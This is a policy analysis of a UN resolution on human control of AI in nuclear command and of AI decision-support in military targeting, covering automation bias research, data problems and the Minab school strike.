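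The annual resolution supporting the ban treaty passed the same day by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The AI resolution had almost the same number of supporters but far fewer opponents. Many governments that reject a ban on nuclear weapons were apparently unwilling to vote against human control of them, even if they would not vote for it.

According to Mennesson and Harjani, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they could not support the text because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. They were right that the text omits these benefits, as it mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification. But this is a weak reason to vote against the resolution, because a state could install AI that reduces false alarms and still comply with it. France and the United Kingdom had also already promised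 something close to the resolution's main demand, and the Assembly quoted their promise in the preamble.

Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. Patil and Rawat similarly believe the major powers wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain them later. This motive explains the votes better than the stated reason does. The 2022 pledge lets the three states that made it decide which actions are critical, whereas resolution 80/23 covers the whole command system and invites those states to report on it.

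Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss AI in nuclear command among themselves before the General Assembly did. Those states know most about how these systems work, and the American and Chinese presidents reached their understanding without the Assembly. But if Russia meant the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, its approach would leave out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. It would also leave out every country that would suffer from a nuclear war with no say in how one begins. In its resolution, the Assembly noted pledges by China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none by Russia.

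China abstained, though its reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS. Pakistan objected that the text left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and what they disclose. The first objection is consistent with Pakistan's submission, since the resolution does not address surveillance or entangled conventional forces. But Pakistan's abstention is awkward because it had urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control. The second objection may matter more to Pakistan than it did in April, because a state with a small arsenal has more to lose by publishing how it commands its weapons.

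Germany, Japan and South Korea did not vote against the text. Doing so would have been hard to reconcile with what they wrote in April, particularly for Japan and South Korea, which had endorsed the language of the 2022 pledge. All three rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and the United States requested the vote and opposed the text.

Delegates voted separately on two paragraphs, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. One paragraph expresses concern that technical faults in AI, including hallucinations (false outputs that look convincing), could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The full Assembly adopted it by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. The other paragraph put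 the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. Eight states voted against that paragraph.

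## What can go wrong when AI helps choose targets?

The promises about nuclear weapons don't rule out software that advises the person who decides. In conventional war, armed forces already use such software to find people and buildings to attack. According to the Red Cross's submission to the United Nations, these decision-support systems draw on satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and phone signals.

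The law of armed conflict requires whoever approves an attack to distinguish fighters and military sites from civilians and to take all feasible precautions. They must also call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

### From data to strike

American and NATO forces follow six phases of targeting, according to academics from Queen Mary University of London, the Asser Institute in The Hague and two other universities. Commanders set objectives, develop and rank targets, match weapons to them, assign forces, carry out the attack and assess the result. The academics say armed forces increasingly use AI to develop targets, match weapons to them and carry out attacks.

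Faults can enter much earlier, through the data. El Salvador warns about databases that are unrepresentative or contain historical data. Serbia fears that software trained on unrepresentative data may misidentify civilians or endanger ethnic or national groups. Suppose developers train a system on the phone records of known fighters, most of whom come from one region. The system may then treat a habit common in that region, such as swapping SIM cards because coverage is poor, as a sign of being a fighter. It would still do well in tests on the same records.

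The Red Cross adds that even good data can lose its value soon after a war starts, because each side changes its behaviour and tries to deceive the other. Civilians also change their behaviour, and those who flee, share phones or travel at night to avoid shelling no longer resemble the civilians in the training data.

An enemy can also tamper with the system. Spain describes data poisoning, in which attackers alter training data to make the software fail, and cyberattacks that manipulate or disable it. The United Kingdom adds corrupted hardware and interference with communications. Ukraine, which uses military AI in its war with Russia, fears that an intruder could take away a system's ability to select targets. The United Kingdom also thinks attackers may want to undermine confidence in a system. They could succeed even if they change very little, because commanders who learn that someone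 had access for a day will struggle to tell which recommendations to discard.

Pakistan is concerned that a system tested in one environment may not perform reliably in a more complicated one. The Netherlands mentions that systems can adapt poorly to context and even to military jargon. Spain wants developers to assess every system in a different setting from the one they trained it in. This would catch some failures, but a test can't fully reproduce an opponent who is trying to fool the software.

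Switzerland says AI may identify a person or object from its training data but lacks the understanding of context and the value judgements that the law requires. The United Kingdom notes that people often cannot tell how or why a system produced its result. An officer who receives only the output "fighter, 87%" doesn't know whether it rests on a photograph of the man with a rifle or on his calls to a cousin, and so can't check the evidence behind it.

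Norway, South Korea and Pakistan warn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Pakistan adds that commanders may later blame the AI for their decisions. The Red Cross says the bias is especially strong under pressure, and that an officer who attacks solely on a system's advice acts as "a human rubber stamp". AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, points out that recommendations also restrict the choices people consider. For example, an officer comparing three proposed strikes may not think of waiting.

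### Why most of the flags can be wrong

The arithmetic of false alarms about troop movements also applies when a system identifies people as fighters. In an invented example, a system scans 100,000 people, 500 of whom are fighters. It finds 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters (500) | 475 | 25 |
| Civilians (99,500) | 1,990 | 97,510 |

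The system flags 2,465 people, and about four in five of them are civilians.

Human review could remove most of these errors if reviewers had enough time. An analyst who spent half an hour on each flag would need more than 1,200 hours. Spending 20 seconds on each would take less than 14 hours, but 20 seconds is barely long enough to read the screen.

A second source of evidence would help a great deal if it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently. In that case, 451 fighters and about 40 civilians would be flagged by both sources, so only 8% of those flags would be wrong. But if both sources relied on the same phone records, the second would repeat many of the first one's mistakes and make them look confirmed.

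### Legal judgements inside the software

Switzerland warns that developers may build an overly permissive reading of the law into a system's design or training data, for example by broadening the definition of a lawful target or accepting more civilian deaths per strike. This problem would remain even if the software worked perfectly. The mistake would affect every search the software runs, whereas a legal adviser who makes it once affects only one attack.

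If developers train a system on past strikes as examples of lawful targets, it will reproduce whatever standards officers applied when they approved those strikes, even if no one intends it to. A reviewer who checks only whether a new target meets those standards will find that it does. Switzerland fears that this could gradually weaken the protection the law gives civilians.

Israeli forces in Gaza used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected fighters. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those reports were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, more careful operators would have made only a limited difference, because their superiors had already decided how much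 doubt to accept.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

Kahn and colleagues also ran what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, compared the wings and tails of aircraft with a guide to judge whether each aircraft was friendly or enemy. They had seven or ten seconds, and some of the features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

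The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but this finding is less secure. The cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total, and the percentages are based on 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept a correct answer may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

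Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment did not vary how much training people received. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also did not test whether people notice a danger that the system has missed. Judging ten aircraft in a survey is very different from reviewing hundreds of targets during a war.

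Other research suggests that professionals may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate. Improving the software could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

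### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven, the American targeting system, had recommended the site.

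The error seems to have begun with old data. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military intelligence record. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review and reported four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline mentions only AI.

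Old records can cause such a strike without AI. After US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials blamed outdated maps and databases. Maven may have reduced the time available to notice such errors. Kahn and colleagues write that it reportedly gave commanders in the Iran war, within minutes, information that used to take hours or days to get. There were also fewer staff to check the results, so a mistake in the database was more likely to lead to a strike.

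The Pentagon has not commented, so it is impossible to say how much AI contributed. In October David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that wouldn't establish whether the person had looked at a recent image of the building.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could prevent a similar error if the software compares old records with new images, but checking them against other old records would achieve little.

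### The argument that AI protects civilians

Several governments expect AI to make attacks more careful. South Korea says it can help forces tell fighters from civilians, estimate the harm an attack would cause and see when they should take precautions. The Netherlands argues that a fuller picture of civilian life can reduce misidentification, and that AI can help investigators find out who was responsible for civilian deaths. India and Israel say, without giving examples, that AI may improve compliance with the law. Israel concludes that states should not stigmatise the technology, and does not mention Lavender.

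Russia expects AI to reduce accidental strikes on civilians and to limit the harm caused by operators' mental or physical state and their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Software does not get tired or want revenge. But an operator's moral beliefs can also stop an unlawful attack, so removing their influence would not always protect civilians.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

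To decide between the two views, researchers would need to compare similar attacks with and without AI support, under the same rules on acceptable civilian harm. Independent investigators would have to establish who died. Armed forces would also have to disclose how often operators rejected the software's recommendations, and how often those rejections were correct.

The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. Suppose AI halves the share of mistaken strikes from 10% to 5%, but lets a force carry out 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000. Mistaken strikes would rise from 100 to 150. The Netherlands acknowledges that finding targets faster and on a larger scale may make conflicts more lethal. An increase in scale is quite realistic. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. None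 of the five governments, the Red Cross or the two academic groups provides figures on errors.

### What counts as human control?

Norway wants "meaningful human control" over military AI, particularly over systems close to combat, such as decision support. It says operators need an interface that lets them identify and correct unintended consequences. Switzerland instead says that all critical military decisions, especially those on the use of force, require "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Indonesia says the legal, moral and technical questions raised by meaningful control are still unresolved, and it wants states to agree on what such control involves.

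The Dutch government argues that more human control does not always make AI more responsible, and that states should decide case by case how much is necessary. This is convincing for some defensive weapons, since a ship's crew may not have time to approve each shot at incoming missiles. It is less convincing for strikes on buildings, because there is usually time for a person to check the target. The problem with a case-by-case approach is that the armed force that wants to move quickly also decides how much control is needed.

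Russia rejects the term "meaningful human control", saying it generally has no legal bearing and only politicises discussion. It would let each state choose its own form of control. Some of the methods it suggests are more concrete than the term it rejects, such as limits on the types of targets and on the area, duration and scale of use. However, Russia also counts greater reliability as a form of control, and would allow a higher-level control system to intervene instead of a human operator.

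The Red Cross argues that people, not software, must judge whether an attack is lawful and comply with the law. A system's output can inform their judgement but cannot replace it. The Red Cross also recommends legal reviews, user training, reviews after each operation and limits on how forces use these systems.

AutoNorms says the person would need to understand the system and its effects, be able to deliberate and decide in time, and have clear responsibility for the result. These requirements are more useful than a general call for control, because an inspector could ask an officer what a recommendation was based on and how long the review took. The researchers want governments to record problematic practices as well as good ones.

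The Queen Mary and Asser group argues that human control over decision-support systems is often superficial. It cites research on how people interact with these systems but gives no figures for how often this happens. Its view is not fully independent of AutoNorms's, since the University of Southern Denmark took part in both submissions. The group's most important argument is that governments have paid so little attention to the problem because they regard decision-support systems as mere tools and assume that human reviewers will catch the errors. Russia's submission fits this description, since one of the ways it lists to reduce the risks of military AI is to prioritize AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions.
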